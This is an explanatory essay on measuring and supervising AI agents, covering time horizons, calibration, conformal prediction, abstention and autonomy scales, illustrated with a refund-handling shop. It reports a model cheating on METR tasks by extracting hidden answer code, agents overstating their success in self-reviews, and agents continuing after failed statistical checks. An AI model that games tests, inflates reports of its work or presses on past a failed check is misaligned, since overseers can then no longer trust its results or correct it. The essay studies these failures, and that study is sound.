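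METR has since changed its tests. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a set of conceptual arguments and a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's updated horizon chart. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

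### How the horizon changes with the work

A model's time horizon differs between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the best models of the time had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on software, mathematics contests and science questions, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen or using a web browser. Those models are long out of date, but a gap that large means that a model's horizon for programming is a poor guide to how well it can use a computer in this way. For one of the computer-use tests, the developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate clicks, which skill at programming would not prevent.

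In some kinds of work, length is a poor predictor of difficulty. A question about an hour-long video may need only two moments from it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolated from this gradual decline that the model's success rate would fall below half only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes, and it declined to treat this as a horizon. METR also found that the price a client paid for a freelance programming job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed at it.

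The shop could easily make the same mistake by assuming that larger refunds or longer complaints are harder to handle, and extrapolating from that. It should first plot success against refund size or complaint length on requests it has already tested. METR left out a benchmark if, for more than half the models, doubling task length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%.

Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Kwa, West and colleagues rated the longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 factors, such as irreversible mistakes and surroundings that change while the agent works. The average task had 3.2 of these factors, and none had more than 8. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than the length of those tasks would suggest. In later work, METR also found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic checks.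 Lee (2026) adds in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, and colleagues may disagree about whether someone did it well.

Grading can change a horizon more than any of this. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

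| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The middle figure is especially uncertain because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which also suits the shop, where nobody would call it a success if the agent settled a request by altering the delivery record. But a model that cheats might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut, so 11.3 hours may underestimate what it could do. METR also believes the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat.

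### Benchmarks and real research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of the company's own research tasks that its agents completed on their own. Between March and October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

These success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. A logistic curve through the two October figures, placed at the geometric midpoints of their ranges, crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at 16 minutes. Naam also gets about 16 minutes, after raising the success rates to allow for impossible tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes for a similar chart from Google. The agreement with the two-point curve is partly luck, since that curve makes no such allowance and 16 minutes is far outside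 the range of its data.

Naam concludes that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He compares OpenAI's 16 minutes with a projected 80% horizon of nearly nine hours, which is 33 times as long. For Google, the projected horizon is 41 times as long.

Much of that gap could come from differences in what the figures measure. METR times people who are new to the task, as a freelancer would be, while an OpenAI researcher already knows the code. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. A tenfold correction would reduce Mythos Preview's 4 hours to 24 minutes. It would still leave Naam's projection more than three times too long, but he calculated that projection from a general capability score rather than measuring it. The calculation assumes that the horizon doubles with every five points on the score, and it extends to models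 that METR's older tasks could not measure.

The tasks are also selected differently. METR chooses its tasks and checks that people can do them. OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, and as they come to trust an agent they may give it harder work, which would hold down its success rate even as it improved. The agents, models and definitions of success differ too, so neither 4 hours nor 16 minutes is the "true" 80% horizon. But Naam argues persuasively that a company that wants to hand its own messy work to an agent should give more weight to records of messy work.

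OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work would be more useful to such a company than any horizon. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists success rates for broader categories, including 69% for communication tasks and 58% for analysis.

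### Carrying results to a new setting

A team can forecast how often agents will succeed on its own work by weighting the success rate for each kind of task by that kind's share of the work. If its tasks resemble OpenAI's, a team that splits them evenly between monitoring training runs and launching them would expect agents to succeed 57% of the time, while a team that only writes code for running models would expect 25%.

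The shop can do the same before it opens a furniture branch. Suppose it expects 60% of the branch's requests to be routine, 25% to have conflicting records and 15% to be disputes. The forecast error rate is:

0.60 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.091

The agent should therefore get 90.9% right. This prediction holds only if the branch's requests of each kind are as hard as the shop's and the same decisions are correct at both. Logs from a new courier would break the first condition, and a different return window would break the second.

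Reweighting can also magnify the uncertainty in a small test. Suppose the 60% on disputes comes from 20 cases, of which the agent got 12 right. The 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. Treat the other two rates as exact, and the overall forecast is:

| | Share of disputes | Forecast success rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present shop | 2% | 97.5% | 97.0% to 97.9% |
| Furniture branch | 15% | 90.9% | 87.3% to 94.0% |

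The same 20 cases are enough for the first forecast but too few for the second. The shop should test more disputes before opening the branch, because disputes now account for most of the uncertainty.

Statisticians can also reweight individual cases without sorting them into kinds. They give each tested case a weight of P_new(x)/P_old(x), which is how common such a case is in the new setting divided by how common it was in the test. If orders with several items made up 5% of the test and will make up 20% at the branch, each one counts four times. If the test contained no such cases, as with the new courier's logs, P_old(x) is zero and the weight is undefined.

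The shop can still calculate the best and worst possible overall success rates. Suppose it begins to sell goods from outside sellers, whose records the agent has never seen, and these goods account for 5% of requests. The agent gets 97.5% of the other requests right. Its overall success rate will be 92.6% if it gets every new request wrong and 97.6% if it gets every one right. It would meet a 95% overall standard by getting just under half of the new requests right, but the shop sets a separate standard for each kind of request and has no evidence about whether the agent would meet the one for this kind.

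Research on AI agents has a similar gap. Most of the tasks in METR's older suite have answers that a program can check, and no weighting of those results would measure how well a model judges which experiment is worth running. METR had to test that kind of work directly. In one of the new tasks, according to Newsroom America, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

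A difficulty model can suggest what to expect from a new kind of case. To find out how far to trust it, the shop can leave out one kind of request it has already tested, predict the agent's success on it from the others, and compare the prediction with the real result. For the second agent, the single-ability curve predicted 76% success on disputes, and the actual rate was 85%. If the curve is often off by that much, the shop can use it to choose which new requests to test first, but should not rely on it to let the agent settle any of them alone.

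## Whether the system can recognise its own limits

If the shop's agent could recognise which unfamiliar requests it would get wrong and pass them to the clerk, the shop would not have to predict them. Declining to act and passing a case to a person is called abstention. An agent that abstains on the right cases can be given more freedom than its average success rate would justify, because that average includes the cases it would hand over.

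### The reject rule

In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition machine should refuse to answer. The machine should give its most probable answer if that answer's probability is above a threshold, and otherwise reject the case. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule makes fewer errors while rejecting the same share of cases.

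The threshold depends on the costs. For the shop, it is the break-even success rate. The shop now compares that rate with the agent's chance of being right about a particular request, rather than with the agent's success rate on all requests of that kind.

The break-even rate for conflicting records is 95.8%, and the agent's 90% average falls short of it. But suppose the agent is 99% confident about 400 of the 800 conflicting requests, 96% about 200, 80% about 100 and 52% about the last 100, and that it is right exactly that often in each group. The shop can then choose how confident the agent must be to act alone:

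| Lowest confidence at which the agent acts | Requests it settles alone | Wrong | Error rate | Total monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never acts alone | 0 | 0 | – | $2,560 |
| 99% | 400 | 4 | 1.0% | $1,952 |
| 96% | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | $1,936 |
| 80% | 700 | 32 | 4.6% | $2,696 |
| 52% | 800 | 80 | 10.0% | $4,800 |

The costs include the clerk's reviews and the errors she misses. Their total is lowest when the agent acts alone only if it is at least 96% confident. It then settles three quarters of the conflicting requests itself, and the clerk reads 200 instead of all 800.

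Lowering the threshold to 80% adds 100 decisions, and a fifth of them are wrong. The overall error rate rises only from 2.0% to 4.6%, which can make the change look harmless, so the shop should judge a threshold by the error rate among the cases it adds.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's confidence is calibrated if the agent is right as often as it claims to be. Its confidence discriminates if the agent tends to be more confident about requests it gets right than about those it gets wrong. An agent can have either property without the other, so the Princeton reliability study scored them separately.

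An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still have confidence scores that are useless for deciding when to stop. Suppose a second agent also gets 90% of conflicting requests right, but states 90% confidence on every one. If the shop sets the confidence threshold above 90%, the agent hands off all 800 requests. At 90% or below, it settles all 800 and gets 80 wrong.

| | Same confidence every time | Four levels of confidence |
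|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Average gap between confidence and success rate | 0 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Requests that meet the 95.8% threshold | 0 | 600 |

The AUC, the measure from the sepsis studies, here compares the agent's confidence in correct and wrong decisions, with ties counting as half.

A third agent might state 60% when it is right and 50% when it is wrong. Its calibration is poor, but a threshold of 55% would catch every error. The shop could also correct the calibration by replacing each stated confidence with how often the agent was right at that level. It can't correct poor discrimination this way, because replacing every 90% with another number would not show which requests are risky.

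Real agents can have this problem. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents reviewed software fixes written by the same model and estimated the chance that each fix worked. For GPT-5.2-Codex, recalibration cut the average gap between confidence and success from 0.42 to 0.01. But the AUC of its reviews was only 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.70), so the reviews may have been no better than chance at telling good fixes from bad ones.

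### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, doesn't require calibrated confidence. It turns a model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate. For the refund agent it would work like this:

1. The shop takes 399 past requests with conflicting records, chosen at random, whose right answers it knows and which nobody used to build or adjust the agent.
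2. For each request, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the agent gave to the right answer. A high score means that the agent thought the right answer unlikely.
3. It sorts the scores. For a 95% guarantee, it takes the one in position (399 + 1) × 0.95 = 380, counting from the smallest, as the cutoff.
4. For a new request, it scores both "refund" and "refuse" in the same way and keeps every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.
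5. If one answer remains, the agent acts on it. If both remain, the request goes to the clerk.

With the four levels of confidence above, the cutoff would be about 0.52. If the agent gives a request an 80% chance of deserving a refund, the scores are 0.20 for "refund" and 0.80 for "refuse", so only "refund" remains. At 52%, the scores are 0.48 and 0.52, so both answers remain and the clerk decides.

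The guarantee assumes that the new request comes from the same source as the 399 old ones. If it does, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any position when all 400 scores are ranked, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the cutoff. This is true even if the agent's probabilities are badly wrong, though a poor agent will leave both answers in the set more often.

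The 95% applies to the sets, averaged over all requests, not to the decisions the agent makes alone. A set with both answers always contains the right one, so every miss is on a request that the agent settles. In the example, the agent would settle 700 of the 800 requests and get 32 wrong. That is 4% of all requests but 4.6% of those it settled, which is above the shop's limit of 4.2%. If an agent settled only half its requests, a 5% miss rate overall would mean that 10% of its own decisions were wrong.

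If the shop wants a stricter guarantee of 98%, the cutoff rises to 0.80, and the agent also hands over the requests about which it is 80% confident. It handles the remaining 600 requests itself and makes 12 errors. To guarantee 99.75% for disputes, the shop would need at least 399 past disputes, or two months' worth. With fewer, the required position is beyond the end of the list, so every set contains both answers.

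None of this holds if the new requests differ from the old ones, because the rank argument requires their scores to come from the same source. Suppose the agent misreads the new courier's return code on 9% of routine requests and assigns the wrong answer a 99% probability each time. The right answer's score is 0.99, so the set contains only the wrong answer, and the agent acts on it. The shop needs a fresh calibration sample that includes the new logs, but it could not learn this from the method.

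### A delivery truck that estimates its own chances

An agent that plans by simulating the consequences of its actions can do more than state a probability. Israelsen and colleagues use this ability in Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), a framework in which an agent reports on five aspects of its own competence. For the doughnut truck, they would be:

| Factor | What it assesses | What would lower it for the truck |
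|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Whether the agent has correctly understood the task | Unclear instructions from the supervisor |
| Model and data validity | Whether its model of the world matches what it observes | A coarser model of how the truck and the gang move |
| Solver quality | Whether its planning method is good enough for the task | Less computation for each decision |
| Expected outcome | Whether the likely results meet the standard | A compulsory detour or a tighter deadline |
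| Past experience | How it has done on similar tasks | Earlier failures on the same roads |

To assess the expected outcome, the agent simulates its plan many times and gives each run a total reward. The evaluator sets the lowest acceptable reward, z*. The agent then calculates U, the average amount by which the runs exceed z*, and D, the average amount by which they fall short, counting a run as zero in whichever average does not apply to it. In the simplest version, the measure is:

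I = (U − D) / (U + D)

The measure runs from −1, when every run falls short of the standard, to 1, when every run exceeds it. Suppose the truck earns 1,000 points for arriving, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and loses 100 for each time step on the way. With z* at 0, it has to arrive within ten steps to meet the standard. If 60 of 100 simulated runs arrive after six steps (400 points) and 40 end in capture after two (−1,200 points), U is 240 and D is 480. The measure is −0.33, even though the truck usually succeeds, because each capture loses three times as many points as an arrival earns.

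In one of the paper's simulations, the gang caught the truck in slightly more than half of 10,000 runs on a typical road network. The measure was negative because of the conditions, since the plan was the best possible one. Across three other networks, confidence rose with the number of escape routes.

Solver quality compares the rewards from the truck's own planner with those from a trusted planner that uses more computation. A score of 1 means they do equally well, and 0 means the truck's planner is much worse. On a network of 13 intersections, planners that looked 6 to 10 moves ahead did about as well as the trusted one. On a network of 45, planners that looked 7 or 10 moves ahead did far worse than one that looked 25 ahead. A truck that had worked well on the small network could therefore report, before setting out, that it was not competent on the large one.

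Israelsen and colleagues trained neural networks on 341 random road networks to predict the trusted planner's rewards, because running that planner before every delivery would remove the benefit of having a faster one. They also describe an experiment in which 255 people decided whether to authorise deliveries. Those who saw the truck's reports on both expected outcome and solver quality did significantly better than the others.

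FaMSeC only reports an agent's confidence, whereas competence-aware systems use such estimates to change how much supervision they work under. Israelsen and colleagues worked out in detail how to compute only two of its factors, expected outcome and solver quality. They acknowledge that the method needs an agent that can predict full outcomes, assumes the agent's perception is accurate, and depends on people to set sensible standards. A mid-range score can also hide a small chance of a very large loss, so the measure cannot replace a hard limit on severe harm. Most importantly, the agent generates the evidence from its own model of the task. If the model omits a road closure, every simulated run will use that road successfully.

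### Language models' forecasts of their own success

A language-model agent usually has no simulator of its task, so researchers mostly ask it how likely it is to succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for this estimate before each of 1,140 short programming tasks. All the models were overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among the Claude models, where each improved on the one before.

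A second experiment offered each model a series of nine contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it solved the task and lost $1 if it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models' choices were roughly rational given their forecasts of success, but those forecasts were too high, so the models accepted too many contracts.

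Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more as they saw the results of earlier contracts, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They became only slightly better at telling which contracts they could complete. A refund agent that learned this way would pass more requests to the clerk, including many it would have got right.

In two studies, agents' forecasts did not reliably improve once they had started work. Barkan and colleagues also asked for a new forecast after every step of longer programming tasks, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. Kaddour and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 harder tasks and found that its confidence instead fell during 97% of them, but by about as much when it succeeded as when it failed.

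Reviews of the finished work were far too optimistic:

| Model | Actual success rate | Average forecast after the work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |

Forecasts made before the work tended to separate successes from failures slightly better than these reviews did, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix makes the reviewer more confident. For one task, the estimated chance of success rose from 45% before any code was written to 82% once there was a fix to review, but the fix failed.

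Asking the reviewer to look for bugs helped in some cases. In an ordinary review, the reviewer gave one faulty fix an 85% chance of working. When told to look for bugs, it found that another part of the program would discard the new data, and gave the fix a 25% chance. For Claude and Gemini, these instructions lowered confidence more on bad fixes than on good ones, but the difference was again not statistically significant. For GPT, they lowered confidence equally on both, and simple recalibration could have done the same with less computation.

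Newer models have since replaced all of these. *Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small and large models on command-line tasks, still found every model overconfident when it forecast its success from the task description alone. On the easier of two benchmarks, the forecasts were too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder benchmark, the models lowered their forecasts, but not by enough, and the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points. A correction worked out on easy tasks would therefore be slightly too small for hard ones.

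### Agents that continue when they should stop

An agent can also carry on after finding clear evidence that it should stop. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 97 tasks based on Lean Six Sigma, a method of improving industrial processes that has explicit statistical rules. For example, an engineer must check that a gauge gives repeatable readings before using them to analyse why parts vary. If the gauge fails the check, the analysis is worthless however well the engineer does it.

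The agent should proceed, switch to another analysis or stop, depending on what the data show. For 40 decision points, the researchers prepared both data that passed the check and data that failed it, so an agent could not do well by always continuing or always stopping. The agents decided correctly 92% of the time when they should have proceeded, and 19% of the time when they should have switched or stopped.

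Agents reported a correct result for the check in 272 of the cases where they should not have gone ahead, but still took the wrong route in 201 of those 272. Tasks that required a diversion were the hardest. Eleven of the 13 agents did not get any of these 18 tasks right on all three attempts, and the best agent got only two right on all three.

The scoring is strict because any forbidden calculation counts as an error, even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Industrial quality experts also reviewed a sample of reports from 11 of the agents, judging only the conclusions. They found that the agents were right on 50% of the decisions where they should have diverted or stopped and 75% of those where they should have proceeded. That gap is much smaller than under the strict scoring, but about half the reports at failed checks still relied on invalid evidence. In the shop example,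 the equivalent would be an agent that records a conflict between the courier and warehouse logs and then pays the refund anyway.

The agents may have continued because they treated finishing the analysis as their job. When the instructions added that a justified stop counted as completing the task, GPT-6 Astra's success on decisions to divert or stop rose from 23% to 79%, but its success on decisions to proceed fell from 82% to 67%. The other 12 agents stayed below 50% on decisions to divert or stop.

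In a further test on 32 tasks, stating the statistical rules explicitly raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success at failed checks by 25 points, to 44%, with almost no loss elsewhere. The same wording lowered Astra's success on decisions to proceed by 42 points. The shop would therefore have to test any instruction about when to stop on its own model, using both requests the agent should resolve itself and requests it should pass on.

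Agents did far better on 16 genetics tasks than on the industrial ones. The genetics instructions spelled out what to do after a failed check. Over three attempts, three OpenAI models stopped correctly in 62 of 72 decisions and diverted correctly in 29 of 36. Peng and colleagues warn that the two sets of tasks differed in several ways, so clearer instructions may not explain the whole improvement. Even so, the low industrial scores are not evidence that agents are incapable of stopping.

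### When the situation is unfamiliar

The main objection to relying on a system's confidence is that the system learned it from the same data as its answers, so both can be wrong at once in an unfamiliar setting. The classifier that learned the corners of the picture instead of the shapes of stars and moons could have the same high confidence after the shapes swapped places. If so, abstention would work worst in unfamiliar settings, which is where the shop most needs it.

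One reply is to use a separate detector that ignores the system's confidence and checks whether the situation resembles earlier ones. Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, built one for a robot that looks for people in an office building. It measures the distance d between a description of the current camera image and the most similar place it already knows, and converts this to a probability that the place is known:

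P(known) = exp(−d² / S²)

They used a large collection of photographs of places to set S so that a typical place and its closest match get a probability of 0.5. At twice the distance between them, the probability is 0.06. If the probability is too low, the robot asks a person whether it is competent there and remembers the answer.

In the demonstration, which used recorded images, the robot asked about a corridor and learned that it could find people there. It asked again in a laboratory, where desks and chairs hid people, and learned that it could not. When it repeated the route, it didn't need to ask. The test was small and took place in familiar surroundings, but the robot came to know the laboratory well while also learning that it would do badly there, which shows why recognising a place and being competent in it need separate estimates.

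Planer and Sierchio describe a monitor for their simulated car that predicts how well the car's distance-estimating network will perform in conditions such as darkness. If the network is likely to fail, the monitor suggests an alternative. Their employer, BAE Systems, reports that the monitor identified over 95% of the conditions that affect the network's competence. But the monitor also learned from simulated images, so it too could miss a condition that those images lacked. A detector reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because someone has to choose or train its measure of similarity. For example, a detector that compares the wording of refund requests would not flag a request affected by the warehouse's slow scanner.

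The shop could also run the agent several times on each request and let it act only if the runs agree. How well this works depends on whether the agent's errors vary between runs or repeat. Suppose the shop uses three runs, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong. All three will be right on 72.9% of requests and wrong on 0.1%, so the agent settles 73% of requests and gets about one in 730 of those wrong. But if the agent always gets the same 10% of requests wrong and the rest right, the runs always agree, so it settles every request and still gets 10% wrong.

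Unfamiliar conditions tend to cause the second kind of error, since an agent that misreads a courier's code will probably misread it on every run. Using different models doesn't necessarily help either. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to forecast whether they would solve each task, they agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. When told to look for bugs in the finished work, the models agreed on only 44% of tasks, and 38% of their shared forecasts were right.

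External checks of the operating conditions don't depend on the agent's confidence. The shop's data check sends all parcels from an untested courier to the clerk. It can also block the payment tool when the records conflict, so an agent that notices the conflict and carries on can't make the payment. These checks work only for conditions that somebody has listed and that software can detect. In most of the DMAIC-Bench tasks that called for a diversion or a stop, for example, the agent already had the data for the forbidden analysis, so restricting its access to data would not have prevented the error.

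The shop can combine these methods, using fixed checks for the conditions it knows about, a detector for some of those it doesn't, and the agent's confidence to sort the remaining requests. It also has to check decisions about which the agent was confident, because the clerk sees only the requests the agent passes on and would never see its confident mistakes. Before letting the agent settle the 600 conflicting requests about which it is at least 96% confident, the shop should test a random sample of such requests. By the earlier formula, 71 correct decisions in a row would show with 95% confidence that the agent meets the standard for them, as long as later requests resemble the sample.

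## Granting, widening and withdrawing permission to act

The payment tool still blocks the agent from settling a conflicting request, even after 71 correct decisions in a row. Someone at the shop has to decide whether to lift the block. The shop can also choose an arrangement between blocking the agent and letting it act alone, and this can differ for each kind of request.

### Degrees of supervision

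| Degree | What the agent does | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Recommends a decision | Makes the decision herself |
| Approval | Prepares the payment | Confirms or rejects it before it takes effect |
| Monitoring | Makes the payment after a delay | Watches and can stop it |
| Unsupervised action | Makes the payment at once | Checks a sample afterwards, if anything |

Monitoring works only if the clerk has time to step in before a refund is paid, so the shop would have to hold each payment for a day or so instead of refunding instantly. With about 300 routine requests a day, she still couldn't open every file, and any refund she didn't check would in effect be unsupervised.

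Approval can weaken in the same way. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem for agents that ask permission. If the clerk confirms each payment without reading the file, the agent is acting alone, although nobody decided that it should.

### Published scales of autonomy

Engineers have ranked degrees of supervision for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. It adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which describe the user's role:

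1. As an operator, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user steps in only when the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential.
5. As an observer, the user can read the logs and switch the agent off, but nothing else.

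Another scale, in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025), runs from 0 to 5 and requires an agent at level 3 to be able to recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places the agents it studied at level 2, because they could send email and run commands alone but could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners. A developer could still design such an agent to ask for approval, which would put it at level 4 on the scale by Feng and colleagues, but the agent would be least reliable at asking when approval was most needed.

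Autonomy scales can use the same label differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales. "Collaborator" is level 2 on the scale by Feng and colleagues, where it describes the user, but level 3 on an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, where it describes the AI. A contract that allows "level 3 autonomy" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the scale.

A more serious problem is that one agent can need several levels. Staufer and colleagues applied Feng and colleagues' scale to 30 products and found that a single product could be at level 1 in ordinary chat and between levels 3 and 5 in its research mode. Business agents were often at a low level while someone was building them and at a high level once events such as a new email could trigger them. The refund agent would be at level 5 for routine requests and at most level 1 for disputes. Feng and colleagues also assume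 that the user supervises the agent, but with the refund agent, the customer makes the request and the clerk supervises.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, measure autonomy separately for each kind of work. They count the steps in a task, k, and calculate the success rate SR(k) for tasks of each size. An agent's autonomy is the largest size at which it still meets a required success rate H:

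Autonomy = max{k : SR(k) ≥ H}

Success fell sharply as tasks got longer, even in software engineering, where developers have focused their efforts. Agents did best at self-contained work and worse at finding information or dealing with people, particularly on simple tasks. The formula can hide failures on simple tasks because it counts only the longest tasks on which an agent meets the success threshold. If an agent succeeds on 95% of one-step tasks, 70% of two-step tasks and 85% of three-step tasks, its autonomy at an 80% threshold is 3, even though it misses the threshold on two-step tasks.

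Wang and colleagues suggest giving the agent smaller subtasks when a task is too complex. Errors add up across subtasks, so if there are four independent subtasks and nobody checks them along the way, each needs a success rate of about 95% for the whole task to reach 80%.

### Systems that learn how much supervision they need

A robot can also learn from its supervisor which level suits each situation. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, give a planning program three models:

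- The domain model lists the possible states and actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and the cost of each action.
- The autonomy model lists the levels of supervision and specifies which of them the robot may use for each action in each state.
- The feedback model estimates how likely the supervisor is to approve, reject or override an action, and how much her help costs.

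There are four levels. At level 0 a person does the task, at level 1 the robot asks first, at level 2 it acts while a person stands ready to take over, and at level 3 it acts alone. In each state, the program chooses an action and a level together, to reach the goal at the lowest expected cost. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), a follow-up, requires that the plan never use a level the robot isn't allowed.

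Consider a delivery robot at a closed door. Suppose calling a person to open it costs 10, asking whether the robot may open it costs 3, and the robot's own effort costs nothing. If the supervisor approves with probability a, and a refusal means calling a person anyway, asking costs on average:

3 + 10(1 − a)

This is less than 10 if a is above 30%, so at first the robot should ask at most doors. Each answer improves the estimate of a. At a door where the supervisor always refuses, asking leads to a total penalty of 13, and the robot learns to call a person straight away. At a door where she always approves, the robot could avoid the penalty of 3 for asking by acting alone, but it must first get her permission to try a higher level. Basich and colleagues call this "gated exploration". They also advise starting with tighter limits wherever a failure would have serious consequences.

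They simulated a robot that carried parcels across a campus. It could see the colour of each door, but the meaning of the colours differed between buildings, and it had no information about which crossings had poor visibility. At doors and crossings it began with only levels 0 and 1. On one repeated delivery, the share of its actions at each level changed as follows:

| Level | Delivery 0 | Delivery 25 | Delivery 100 | Delivery 150 |
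|---|---|---|---|---|
| Done by a person | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Approved first | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

By its 150th delivery, after about 275 responses from the supervisor, the delivery robot used the least burdensome level of supervision in nearly every state it could reach. When the start and destination changed each time, it needed about 450 deliveries and 375 responses, but by then it had learned nearly the whole campus. A simulated car that had to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle also improved with experience. It had to ask permission before pulling out, but once in the oncoming lane it couldn't safely stop and wait for an answer, so it had to either drive under supervision or hand over control.

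Basich and colleagues define a robot's competence as the level of supervision that would be most efficient if the robot knew exactly how its supervisor would respond. They point out that this measure describes the robot and the supervisor together, and that a supervisor who misunderstands the robot can lower its competence. By their definition, the same robot could be competent to open a door under one supervisor but not another.

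An agent can reasonably plan around what a particular supervisor approves, but her approval isn't evidence that the work meets a standard. The refund agent gets 40% of disputes wrong. If a clerk noticed only 30% of those errors, she would override 12% of its decisions, and an agent that learned from her overrides would estimate that it was right 88% of the time.

The method also assumes that the supervisor is consistent and that her behaviour eventually stabilises. Even a consistent supervisor can look erratic to a robot that lacks a relevant fact. For example, a robot might be able to push doors open but not pull them, and be unable to tell which kind it is facing. The supervisor's correct answers will seem random to it, and it will settle on a low level of autonomy, which is inefficient but safe. An overly trusting supervisor causes the more dangerous error of too much autonomy, and more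 feedback from her won't correct it. The shop could use the same planning method but have the agent learn from decisions graded by senior staff instead of from the clerk's approvals.

### How much freedom people give an agent

Most people who supervise agents have no such program and just change a setting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how they do this in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

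Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The agent also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic concedes that the agent may not have asked at the right moments.

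The longest turns also grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic argues that models could already handle more independence than users gave them. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

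This is some evidence that the extra freedom did no harm at Anthropic, though Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded. The approval figures alone don't show that the agent deserved more freedom. Users may have turned on automatic approval because clicking was tedious. Experienced users may also be a different mix of people from new users, because some people quit. Suppose 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically and the other 80 don't. If half of the 80 quit and everyone else stays, the share rises to 20 in 60, or 33%, without anyone changing their mind. Users may interrupt more often because they are paying closer attention, setting harder tasks or seeing more mistakes.

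Anthropic notes that software is also unusually easy to supervise because people can test code before they release it. The company uses its findings to argue against rules requiring a person to approve every action, since these could slow the work without making it safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the research on inattentive reviewers supports the argument. The argument is weaker for payments to strangers, where a person may interrupt the agent only after the money has gone.

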